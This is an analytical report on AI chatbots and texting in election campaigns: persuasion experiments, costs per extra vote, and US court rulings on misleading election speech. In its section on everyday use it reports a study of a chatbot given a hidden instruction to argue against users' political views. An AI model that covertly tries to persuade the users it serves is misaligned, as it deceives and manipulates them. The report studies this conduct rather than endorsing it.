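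Appeals to fear and regret both raised petition signing substantially, but neither was among the top three strategies. This is evidence against the idea that AI-written appeals to fear or regret are uniquely powerful in getting people to act. Helping people plan when and where to act did at least as well, and a planning message doesn't have to predict what will happen. Opponents of Measure 5 could ask a patient who already dislikes the measure what time she will vote and how she will get there. If she responds like the petition supporters, the campaign would lose little by leaving out the claim that her clinic could close.

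An alarming forecast might still help start the conversation. A campaign has to get the reader's attention with its first text, and "your clinic could close" may get more replies than "do you have a plan to vote?" The experiment can't show whether it does, because the researchers paid people to talk to the AI.

### Why a signature is not a vote

Signing took a minute or two, and people could do it as soon as the conversation ended. A voter who texts with a campaign on Friday has to remember to vote on Tuesday, get to the polls and perhaps wait in line. In some states, she must also have registered weeks earlier.

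The effect of a conversation can fade before election day. In the study with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also had AI and professional canvassers ask people to donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, though the canvassers had to type rather than talk face to face. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the rest of the study, effects on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The effect after four days would matter more to a campaign, but nobody has measured it.

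The largest difference is that the participants had agreed to take part, earned about £12 an hour and expected to spend time on the task. A campaign texts everyone on a list, and most people may ignore the messages. Suppose 2% of the voters on a list have a real conversation with the chatbot, and that it raises their turnout by 12.8 points, as much as it raised signing in the first petition experiment. The average effect across the whole list is then 0.02 × 12.8, or about 0.26 points, which is about the same as the 0.25 points that Northeastern Global News reports for ordinary texts in 2018. If 10% had a conversation, the effect would be about 1.3 points, which would be large for a text program. The effect therefore depends as much on the share who reply as on how persuasive the AI is.

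Messages also have less room to raise turnout in some elections than to add signatures to a petition that most people have never heard of. Half of the Americans in the *Nature* study already said they were certain to vote.

### Persuasion in everyday use

Chatbots persuade people much less in ordinary use than in paid conversations, at least when they hide their aim. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After a month of normal use, some got a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the normal version for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation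 on the same topic.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes vote in an imaginary referendum. By that measure, the hidden persuasion shifted about 1 vote in 100, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted 21 in 100.

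One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Of the people assigned to hidden persuasion, 40% never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But this explains only part of the gap. Dividing the effect by the share of people reached, as in a canvassing trial, gives an effect of 0.068 among those who received at least one argument, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably too brief to persuade. A typical hidden-persuasion conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

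A campaign's texting assistant, by contrast, can raise the clinic in its first message. It does not have to wait for an opening, but it still depends on people choosing to talk about politics. Few seem to do so unprompted. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterms.

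### How people judge AI outreach

A campaign could lose goodwill by using a chatbot, even an effective one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign wanted to talk with them about an issue they cared about, on which it disagreed with them. The researchers randomly varied whether they would talk with a person or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

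On seven-point scales, people in both the United States and Britain rated AI outreach about 0.6 points less acceptable than human outreach. They also rated the organization behind it about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. People who saw AI as risky reacted most strongly. Openly trying to persuade people had a separate negative effect. It most increased their sense that the outreach threatened their freedom to make up their own minds, by 0.9 points in the United States and 0.8 in Britain.

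People did not react especially badly to AI that tried to persuade them, although the researchers had expected them to. In Britain, some of the penalty for using AI was smaller when the aim was persuasion, perhaps because people already disliked the outreach and had less room to rate it lower.

AI made no detectable difference to whether people said they were willing to take part in the conversation. This finding may matter more than the others to a campaign that cares only about the next election, because it could keep its conversations and deal later with the damage to its reputation or to trust in campaigns generally.

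People in this study judged an imagined approach from an opponent. The clinic text would go mainly to people who already oppose Measure 5, and they may not mind a machine that agrees with them. But people who had actually used the chatbot with the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased than the normal version and were less willing to recommend it, although most could not have known what it was trying to do.

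Disapproval does not necessarily protect people from persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. That gives campaigns a reason to make a chatbot look neutral. Researchers have not found that simply telling people AI wrote a message weakens its effect.

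### Turnout remains unmeasured

The studies that come closest to measuring turnout relied on self-reports, and they tested neutral information rather than warnings of loss. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a trial of a nonpartisan AI voter guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot called BallotBot and found no clear effect on whether people said they had voted.

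Some researchers test messages on simulated voters. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), a language model simulates social media users who see messages such as "VOTE OR BE SILENCED!" and outputs 1 for voting or 0 for abstaining. This can help researchers check a design before they spend money on it. It can't show how voters respond to a threat, because the output depends on the model's training and instructions, not on a person's decision about whether to vote.

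Campaigns have begun using conversational AI, although no one has published such a test. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that before the state's supreme court election in April 2026, an AI assistant offered to answer voters' questions by text in support of Chris Taylor. Taylor won, but her victory alone can't show whether the assistant changed turnout. Trials from the November 2026 midterms may still appear, since election offices can take weeks or months to record who voted.

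A useful trial would randomly assign voters to the conversational assistant, an ordinary reminder or no message, and then check the voter file for everyone assigned, including those who never replied. By the sample-size formula, detecting an advantage of a quarter of a percentage point over the ordinary reminder when turnout is 50% would require about 627,000 people for each of the two messages. The 2018 texting trial was big enough for that. To learn whether warnings of loss add to the assistant's effect, the researchers would also need two versions of it, one that warned people about the clinic and one that only helped them plan to vote.

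## What campaigns have done with AI, and what it costs

By the November 2026 midterms, the opponents of Measure 5 could have hired one of several companies to text voters with an AI assistant. Most American political consultants used AI every day by then, mainly for office work. Reports on AI texting describe messages that offer to answer questions, not warnings of loss. AI has made an extra version of a message almost free to write, but a campaign still has to pay to send it and voters may not read it, so an extra vote costs nearly as much as before.

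### What consultants use AI for

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a bipartisan trade group, surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026. According to its report, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 57% used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier, and 83% used it at least weekly, up from 59%. Among Republicans, 64% used it daily, compared with 49% of Democrats. Each survey has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too small to explain the rise, but members who like AI may have been more likely to respond.

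Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in campaign technology for the left, cites 87% for daily AI use. That number comes from a different survey, of campaigners and strategists, so it doesn't show that use grew further after March.

People who use AI daily may use it only for small tasks. Three-quarters of the AAPC members used AI for standalone tasks such as asking a chatbot a question, and only 11% called it a core part of what they sell to clients. About 13% regularly used AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Higher Ground's notes on California's 2026 primary describe campaigns using AI in similar ways, to draft fundraising copy, sift through campaign finance records and summarize what voters had told canvassers.

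### Texts that answer back

AI texting is newer and more relevant to loss warnings. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), an NPR report from July, describes how it works. According to Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when somebody replies. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, advises campaigns to introduce themselves in a sentence and then ask a question. The campaign supplies the material the AI draws on.

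Convos says it worked for 10 campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and had signed about half of those by July. Nobody has a count for the whole industry, but CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), published four days before the election, reports that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with AI. For example, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, used chatbots to make voters feel heard, even though he described himself as personally "pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centers that lack local support.

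The best-documented program ran during Wisconsin's supreme court race in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, the group behind it, told Wisconsin Public Radio that it texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000, or about 0.9%, responded. It chose voters it had identified as undecided, so the program was at least as much about persuasion as turnout.

### Alarm before AI

Campaigns were sending manipulative messages long before they had language models. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (Mathur and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and political organizations in the 2020 election cycle, looking for six tactics that push people to open an email. Three deceive the reader through the email's layout, for example with a sender line that makes the message look like part of an ongoing conversation. The median active sender used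 these 5% of the time. The other three, which include sensational clickbait, exploit curiosity or put pressure on the reader, and the median active sender used them 37% of the time.

The study shows that pressure and sensationalism were routine in 2020, but its figures don't show how often these took the form of a predicted loss. Clickbait isn't always alarming, as in the subject line "Did you see this?", and a line such as "Measure 5 would close your clinic" is alarming without hiding anything.

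Mathur and colleagues also found that senders refined their tactics through A/B tests, which means sending different versions of a message to different people and keeping the one that gets the better response. Campaigns were therefore already choosing wording this way, and AI can give them many more versions to test.

### Few examples of AI-written alarm

Javaid, Wisconsin Public Radio and Higher Ground Labs don't describe any AI-written text that warned people of a loss to get them to vote. The Wisconsin assistant introduced itself as a virtual assistant and invited questions about Chris Taylor's record. The AI robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary concerned turnout, but they told people to stay home.

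The harsher uses of AI have been in video. Deseret News reports that in the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign released an AI-generated scene of his primary opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, and Cornyn answered with an AI video attacking Paxton. Such ads invent scenes involving real people rather than predict what a policy will do.

This is weak evidence that AI-written warnings are rare. Outsiders seldom see campaign text messages, and a staffer who pastes in a chatbot's wording leaves no trace. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that Brookings' database of AI election content and three others each held fewer than 100 examples a few months before the 2024 presidential election. Campaigns also hide their use of AI. In The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024), three companies said campaigns would buy their tools only if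 the public never found out. Two years later, vendors told Javaid that clients still preferred not to go public.

AI-written warnings are probably most common in fundraising emails. These emails were full of pressure tactics before AI, and Higher Ground's notes list fundraising copy among the things campaigns now use AI to write.

### What an extra vote costs

The cost of turning out one more voter by text is a division:

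cost per extra vote = price per text ÷ effect on turnout

The large 2018 trial found that texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, so a campaign that sends each voter one text needs 400 texts for each extra vote. The price per text depends on the vendor, message length and order size. The table uses three assumed prices and three effects that VoteAmerica or the trial's researchers measured for different texts.

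| Effect on turnout | Texts per extra vote | At 2 cents a text | At 4 cents | At 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 points | 909 | $18 | $36 | $91 |
| 0.25 points | 400 | $8 | $16 | $40 |
| 0.50 points | 200 | $4 | $8 | $20 |

Suppose the opponents of Measure 5 text 50,000 voters at 4 cents each, and the texts raise turnout by 0.25 percentage points. They spend $2,000 and gain 125 votes, at $16 a vote. If a consultant charges another $100 to write the text, each vote costs $16.80, so having AI write it saves 80 cents a vote. A text that raised turnout by 0.30 points would gain 150 votes for the same $2,000, or about $13.33 a vote. That saves about $2.67 a vote, more than three times as much as replacing the consultant.

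The saving grows if the campaign wants many versions. Writing fifty versions at $100 each would cost $5,000, more than twice the cost of sending the messages, and AI cuts the writing cost almost to zero. But the extra versions are worth having only if they bring out more voters, and in experiments on opinion, tailoring the message added little.

Data costs money too. A campaign that wants to text clinic patients has to identify them and get their phone numbers. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) point out that major parties can combine government records with purchased data and traces of people's online activity, while smaller parties often can't afford to. They also stress that AI lowers the cost of creating a message but not the cost of delivering it.

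Delivery costs can fall. Higher Ground describes a California congressional campaign whose two engineers built its system for canvassing, calls and events. The campaign placed 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. If those calls worked as well as ordinary ones, the cost per vote also fell by about three-quarters. Nobody has reported whether they did, and in earlier trials cheap phone banks brought out the fewest voters.

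### What the conversations might add

Vector Political, another AI texting company, told Javaid that by July 2026 it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. It says that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. By those figures, between 0.5% and 2% of the people texted have a long exchange, which is consistent with the number of conversations it reports.

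If the 2.5 million texts went to different voters and led to 25,000 conversations, and those conversations raised turnout among the people who had them by 12.8 percentage points, they would add 3,200 votes across all of the company's clients. Paid conversations with AI raised petition signing by 12.8 points in the first British experiment, but assuming the same increase for voting is very generous.

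Ordinary reminders sent to the same 2.5 million people would add 6,250 votes at the 2018 rate. The conversations alone would match that only if they raised turnout by 25 percentage points among the people who had them. The opening text may also work as a reminder, in which case the program would add 9,450 votes in total, about 50% more than reminders alone. Even a very persuasive assistant improves a texting program only moderately, because about 99 in 100 recipients never have a conversation with it.

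The same assumption gives 1,280 extra votes in Wisconsin, or 0.12 percentage points of turnout among the people texted. The response rate there was also far below the 5–10% that Vector Political reports, though the two programs texted different people with different messages. A campaign deciding whether to buy such a service should ask how many people were texted and how many had a real exchange, because a reply can be a request to stop.

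### Many more versions

A campaign with more versions to choose from might find one that works unusually well, but that version would also be harder to identify. Suppose a national group splits a million voters evenly among 100 texts, and all 100 work equally well. With 10,000 people per text and turnout near 50%, luck alone would typically put the best text about 1.25 points above the average, five times the whole effect of an ordinary text. The group would announce that text as the winner, but it would do no better than the others next time.

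A careful campaign can reduce this problem by pooling texts by subject. If half of the texts mention the clinic and half mention road repairs, the campaign can compare two groups of 500,000 and learn which subject works better. But this comparison tests only two ideas, which a person could have written up in an afternoon.

### Small campaigns with better tools

AI may change more for small campaigns than for large ones. Candidates for a school board or city council usually run without high-powered consultants. In UCI's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), the political scientist Louis DeSipio suggests that AI could help them learn about their district and decide where to spend their time. Small campaigns can afford some AI tools. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs* found that political spending on AI in Texas ranged from software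 subscriptions under $200 to six-figure sums.

Larger firms still have more AI tools. In the AAPC survey, 61% of consultants at firms with 26 or more employees paid for enterprise or custom AI tools, compared with 14% at firms with five or fewer. The gap in using AI agents was smaller, at 49% compared with 33%.

How a small campaign uses AI tools matters more than whether it has them. One campaign for governor in California had volunteers build a canvassing app in a few weeks, and more than 200 people used it to reach over 14,000 doors. In the New Haven trial, a doorstep conversation raised turnout by 8 points, so it took about 13 conversations to produce one additional vote, compared with 400 texts. Opponents of Measure 5 would probably bring out more voters by using AI to organize volunteers to visit their neighbors than by using it to write warnings.

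Small campaigns may also make more mistakes with AI, since they have fewer people to check its messages to voters. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressives, told Javaid that users can get chatbots to say "pretty horrific things", which is worse when the bot speaks in the candidate's voice.

### Different forecasts for different people

A campaign that writes to each voter separately can make predictions that conflict with each other. The opponents of Measure 5 could tell patients that the clinic could close, parents that the after-school program could close, and rural residents that their fire station could close. Suppose the tax cap would force the county to save $2 million, and closing any one of the three would save that much. The county would then need to close at most one. Each warning is still defensible on its own because the closure it describes is possible. A voter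 who saw all three warnings would notice the trick, but the campaign doesn't send all three to the same person.

Campaigns could do this with ordinary mail. AI makes it cheaper, and it also replaces the fixed text with answers that an assistant writes during each conversation. A reporter who obtains one conversation therefore learns little about the others, and the campaign's own staff are unlikely to read 25,000 of them.

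Precise targeting may go along with negative messaging. Simon and Altay cite audits of Facebook advertising in 2020 which found that official campaigns used their most precise targeting mainly for highly negative messages. But they also cite evidence that campaigns in many countries have spent most of their targeting money on ads aimed by a single trait, such as gender, and that people dislike messages that seem tailored too closely to them. AI texting could help campaigns move beyond single-trait targeting, since voters now tell the assistant what worries them. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences.

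### Choosing texts by their replies

A campaign that tests its texts wants to raise turnout, but a local campaign is too small to compare two similar texts by turnout. It can compare replies instead, which arrive within minutes and vary more from text to text. Telling a 5% reply rate from a 6% one takes only about 8,100 people per text.

The natural step is to let software test several texts on small groups, then send everyone else the one that gets the most replies or donations. Most consultants would probably accept this, since 80% of those in the AAPC survey called it ethical to use machine learning to find the ads that persuade best or raise the most money.

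Such a system could come to favor alarm even if nobody on the campaign wanted it to. This is an inference from separate findings, since no published study appears to have followed such a system through an election. Facebook ads meant to make Democrats angry drew more clicks than calmer ones. In Miller and Krosnick's trial, a threat brought in more donations but fewer postcards to the president. The senders that Mathur and colleagues studied were using A/B tests to refine their clickbait, presumably because it got emails opened.

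Choosing messages by reply rate could lose a campaign votes. In an invented example, "Your clinic could close" gets replies from 7% of voters and raises turnout by 0.2 points, while "What time will you vote on Tuesday?" gets replies from 5% and raises turnout by 0.4 points. Software that picks the message with the most replies would choose the warning. Sent to 100,000 people, the warning would bring in 2,000 more replies than the question but 200 fewer votes. If 15% of those extra replies led to real conversations, and each raised turnout by the generous estimate of 12.8 points, the campaign would regain about 38 of those votes.

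Legal review could make the remaining texts harder to refute. A cautious lawyer would cut the false claim about a board vote, and perhaps the dated forecast, but would approve the version that uses "could". If the software then selected the most alarming remaining text, the campaign would end up with an alarming forecast that no event could disprove, even though no one had set out to produce one.

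Alarming messages don't always win such contests, though. Levine and Kline's loss-framed emails got fewer petition signatures, so a system counting signatures would have dropped them. The attack letters in Barton and colleagues' trial raised no more money than the positive ones. An angry text may draw replies from people who want to be left alone, and a system that counted those replies as successes would favor texts that annoy people. A campaign can avoid part of the problem by counting only useful replies, such as questions about where to vote, and by leaving a random group untexted so that it can compare turnout later.

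Alarming messages can still benefit a campaign by raising money. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) speculates that AI attack videos may put off ordinary voters while spreading among supporters and bringing in donations. If so, a message could lose votes and still look like a success to the staff who track fundraising.

### The case that little will change

Simon and Altay argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. Their main reason is that a message has to reach someone and hold their interest before it can have any effect, and voters in a big election already get more messages than they can read. They cite an experiment that removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout. If removing so many ads didn't change turnout, adding some AI-written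 ones probably won't either. They add that anyone who wants to mislead voters could already do it cheaply by twisting a fact or lying.

Voter fatigue could make the price of writing texts even less important than it is now. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told Javaid that she gets up to five political texts a day and can't tell who sends them. Jessica Alter, whose group Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters have begun to tune campaign texts out. Each campaign gains a little by sending another text, but all of them lose as voters stop reading. If the effect of each text halved, a campaign would need 800 texts for each extra vote, which would cost $32 at 4 cents a text.

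Early assessments of the midterms fit this view. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in their ads. James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by AI fakes, won his Senate race in Texas. His win can't show that the fakes had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. Video ads also differ from texts that answer questions.

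Parts of the essay are out of date. Simon and Altay relied partly on reports that campaign staff used AI only for small tasks and lacked the skill to do more. Daily use among consultants has risen by more than half since the 2025 survey, and AI texting has spread from a handful of campaigns to dozens. Their doubts about personalized messages have held up well in later experiments. Most of the evidence that conversations with AI have larger effects has appeared since the essay, but so far it comes only from people whom researchers paid to talk.

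Their argument is also about national elections, where voters have strong loyalties and hear from every side. They accept that AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate. That is often true of a county ballot measure. Many voters will have no settled view of Measure 5, the local paper may have one reporter or none, and a text about the clinic could be the only thing a patient reads about the measure before she votes.

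## US court rulings on false and misleading election speech

American courts have struck down most of the laws against misleading campaign messages that came before them, so such a law might not protect a patient who reads only the clinic text about Measure 5. Courts protect many false political statements, including deliberate lies, and give forecasts even stronger protection because nobody can prove most of them false. Senders have faced liability for lying about how to vote and for trying to scare people out of voting. But the law in these areas is unsettled, since a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 against a Minnesota ban on lies about who may vote.

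### A lie about a medal

The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, who sat on a California water board, told a public meeting that he had won the Congressional Medal of Honor. This was a lie, and the Stolen Valor Act made it a crime. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to strike down the act, for two reasons.

Four of the justices held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. The government can punish fraud and defamation because they cause a further harm, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. Outside a few long-recognized categories like these, a law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to survive strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The four justices thought the government could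 have protected the medal by publishing a list of its recipients.

Justices Breyer and Kagan used a more lenient test and reached the same result. Breyer wrote that a political lie is more likely than other lies to change what people do, but that prosecuting one is also more dangerous because the prosecution could itself change who wins. Even the three dissenters thought the state should not punish supposed falsehoods about history, social science and other matters of public concern. That clearly covers a forecast of what a tax cap will do to a county's services.

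### State laws against campaign lies

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a state may punish campaign lies in general, but two appeals courts have struck down state laws that punished them. The first case began in 2010, when the anti-abortion group Susan B. Anthony List planned a billboard accusing Steve Driehaus, an Ohio congressman, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. He had voted for the Affordable Care Act, and the two sides disagreed about whether it would pay for abortions. Driehaus filed a complaint under an Ohio law against knowingly or recklessly false statements about candidates. The billboard's owner refused to put up the advertisement, and a panel of the state elections commission found, by 2 votes to 1, probable cause to believe the group had broken the law.

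In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, could challenge Ohio's law against false campaign statements without waiting to be prosecuted. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, struck down the law two years later. It found that the Ohio Elections Commission did not screen out frivolous complaints at the start and could not guarantee a final decision before election day. A candidate could therefore use a weak complaint to silence a critic in the last weeks of a campaign, even if the complaint failed after the election. The law also covered trivial falsehoods and companies that merely carried an advertisement.

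*281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014) is closer to the fight over Measure 5. Minnesota had made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make false claims in campaign material about the effect of a ballot question. Groups that campaigned against school funding measures sued, and the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, ruled for them. Anyone could file a complaint, so a measure's supporters could use the law to hurt its opponents. The law also treated an advertisement differently from an editorial that made the same false claim. The court thought answering a false claim would work at least as well as prosecuting it and would restrict less speech.

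Any statement about what a measure would do if passed is a forecast. Minnesota's law would have covered the dated version of the clinic warning if the senders had known the county had no plan to close the clinic, but the Eighth Circuit held that the state could not punish even knowing falsehoods of this kind.

### When an opinion implies a fact

A campaign cannot always avoid liability by presenting a claim as an opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a newspaper columnist suggested that a high school wrestling coach had lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The Supreme Court refused to exempt opinions from defamation law. Someone who says "In my opinion he is a liar" implies that she knows facts that support the accusation. In this case, a jury could check the accusation against the coach's testimony.

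The Court also left much speech protected. A newspaper can be liable for a statement about a public matter only if the statement is provably false, and nobody is liable for words that a reasonable reader would not take as stating actual facts.

By this reasoning, "your clinic could close" might imply that someone has proposed closing it, which is a checkable claim. But a court would first have to find that reasonable readers understand the text that way, and many would take it as a guess about the budget. Defamation law also protects the reputations of people and organizations, and the warning contains no accusation against anyone. Fraud law is a poor fit too, because it requires that someone acted on the lie and lost something as a result, usually money or property. A patient who votes against Measure 5 because of a misleading text has no loss of that kind.

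### Laws on AI fakes

Several states have tried to regulate AI-generated election content, and judges have applied the same principles to those laws. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. He labeled it as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without the label. California's governor signed two bills on election deepfakes that September, and Kohls sued the same day.

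One of the bills, AB 2839, banned "materially deceptive" audio and video about elections and let anyone who received it sue the people who made or shared it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025. The judge agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But the law covered only fakes that might harm a candidate, not those that might help one, and it let people sue even when nobody had been harmed.

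California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast for a government to answer them. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to crowdsourced fact-checks on X, and the judge found that the state had not shown such methods would fail. The law allowed parody with a disclaimer, but the judge wrote that this "would kill the joke" because the required text was so large that it would often have filled the screen.

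He also found the law too vague, because it depended on whether a fake was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's chances. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders could please some voters and offend others. At the hearing, California's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video was illegal. A law against forecasts that are "likely to mislead" voters would face the same objection.

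The other bill, AB 2655, required large platforms to take down election deepfakes that users reported. The same judge struck it down on August 5, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He based the ruling on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed that September. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the lawyers who represent Kohls, lists briefs from January and March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled since.

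Like California, Hawaii and Montana have lost in court. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive media" (The Washington Times, 2026). In September another federal judge blocked Montana from enforcing its law on undisclosed AI in political advertisements (Charles, 2026).

Minnesota can still enforce its deepfake law, because no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit refused a request by Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, to block it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), the court found that Kohls had no standing to sue because he labels his videos as parody, so the law doesn't cover them. Franson had shared the Harris video without a label, but she had waited 16 months to challenge the law, which she had voted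 for. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) reports that the court refused a rehearing and that the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X. *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (Weld, 2025) reports that a judge denied X an early ruling in its favor in December 2025 because X had not shown that the law could harm it.

This litigation barely affects the clinic text. AB 2839 applied only to "audio or visual media" that looked like an authentic record. Minnesota's law applies to fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe somebody said or did something they never did. A written warning about a clinic doesn't imitate anyone. Even an AI-generated photograph of the clinic with boarded-up windows would fall outside Minnesota's definition, because it shows no person speaking or acting. A campaign could still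 have AI write thousands of alarming forecasts even if California won every appeal.

Federal law leaves the same gap. It bars candidates and their staff from posing as an opposing candidate or party to damage them, and it bars anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write special rules for AI and said that these bans apply whatever technology the impostor uses. The bans do not address whether a forecast is honest, and they cover only federal campaigns, which excludes county ballot measures. Shapanka notes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that the 2026 races still had no federal rules on AI in elections.

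### A robocall that predicted what would happen to voters

One set of false predictions led to liability. In 2020 two conservative operatives, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, paid for a recorded call that went to about 85,000 people in five states, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. A woman on the recording said that anyone who voted by mail would end up in a public database, which police would use to track down old warrants and credit card companies would use to collect debts. She added that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was "pushing to use" the records to find people for mandatory vaccines.

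The call at issue in the Michigan Supreme Court's *People v. Burkman* (2024) contained a little truth. A state official testified that anyone can buy some of the information in Michigan's voter file. But she did not know of any police force, creditor or health agency that had used it in the ways the call described, and such organizations could get similar data elsewhere for less.

Several courts dealt with the call:

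- **The federal court in New York** ordered Wohl and Burkman to send a corrective call before the 2020 election. In March 2023, Democracy Docket reports, it ruled that they had violated section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act and other civil rights laws. Section 11(b) forbids people to intimidate, threaten or coerce anyone for voting or trying to vote, or to attempt it. They later agreed to pay the plaintiffs $393,000, according to Reagan (2023), in *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail*.
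- **In Ohio** they pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud. The Hill's *Judge says Jacob Wohl, Jack Burkman violated Voting Rights Act, KKK Act* reports a sentence of two years' probation and 500 hours of community service registering voters.
- **In Michigan** prosecutors charged them with trying to deter voters by "menace" or "other corrupt means", and the state's supreme court used the case to narrow the law.

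The New York and Michigan courts disagreed about whether the call was a "true threat", which the First Amendment doesn't protect. The New York judge thought true threats could include threats of nonphysical harm, such as debt collection. The Michigan Supreme Court was unpersuaded and held that a true threat is a threat of violence to be carried out by the speaker or someone under the speaker's control. Here the harm would come from police, creditors and the CDC, over whom Wohl and Burkman had no influence. By that standard, a campaign's warning that the county will close a clinic could never be a true threat, because the campaign doesn't run the county.

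The court left Michigan's prosecutors another way to pursue the charges, ruling that when a case rests on speech alone, the state can punish only intentional falsehoods about voting requirements or procedures that aim to deter or influence a vote. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024), a lower court applied that rule in December 2024 and let the charges go ahead after considering whether the call concerned voting procedures and whether the two men knew it was false.

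Wohl and Burkman's robocall was a forecast, so its legal weakness must come from its other features. It warned of harms that would follow from voting by mail, which a frightened listener could avoid by not voting that way. Its claims about police and creditors were specific enough for an official to contradict. There was also unusual evidence of intent. In emails, the two men had discussed their wish to "hi-jack" the election and their plan to send the call to Black neighborhoods, and Burkman had written that he was pleased by the angry calls they got back.

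The vaccine warning shows how much vague wording helps a defendant. Prosecutors argued that it threatened physical harm, since a forced vaccination would be an assault. The Michigan court rejected this partly because vaccination would first have to become mandatory and the CDC would have to succeed in getting the records. The phrase "pushing to use" helped Wohl and Burkman in the same way that "could" helps the sender of the clinic text.

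Intimidation claims can also fail even when the facts are stronger than those a misleading text provides. In *Fair Fight, Inc. v. Engelbrecht* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia had voiced concern about True the Vote, a group that organized mass challenges to Georgia voters' eligibility, but ruled after a trial that the plaintiffs had not proved a violation of section 11(b).

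### Lies about how to vote

Prosecutors have had trouble with lies about voting procedure too. Before the 2016 presidential election, Douglass Mackey posted fake advertisements telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. The number he gave received texts from at least 4,900 phone numbers. No federal law specifically bans lies like this, so prosecutors charged him under an 1870 statute that forbids conspiracies against people's rights. A jury convicted him in 2023.

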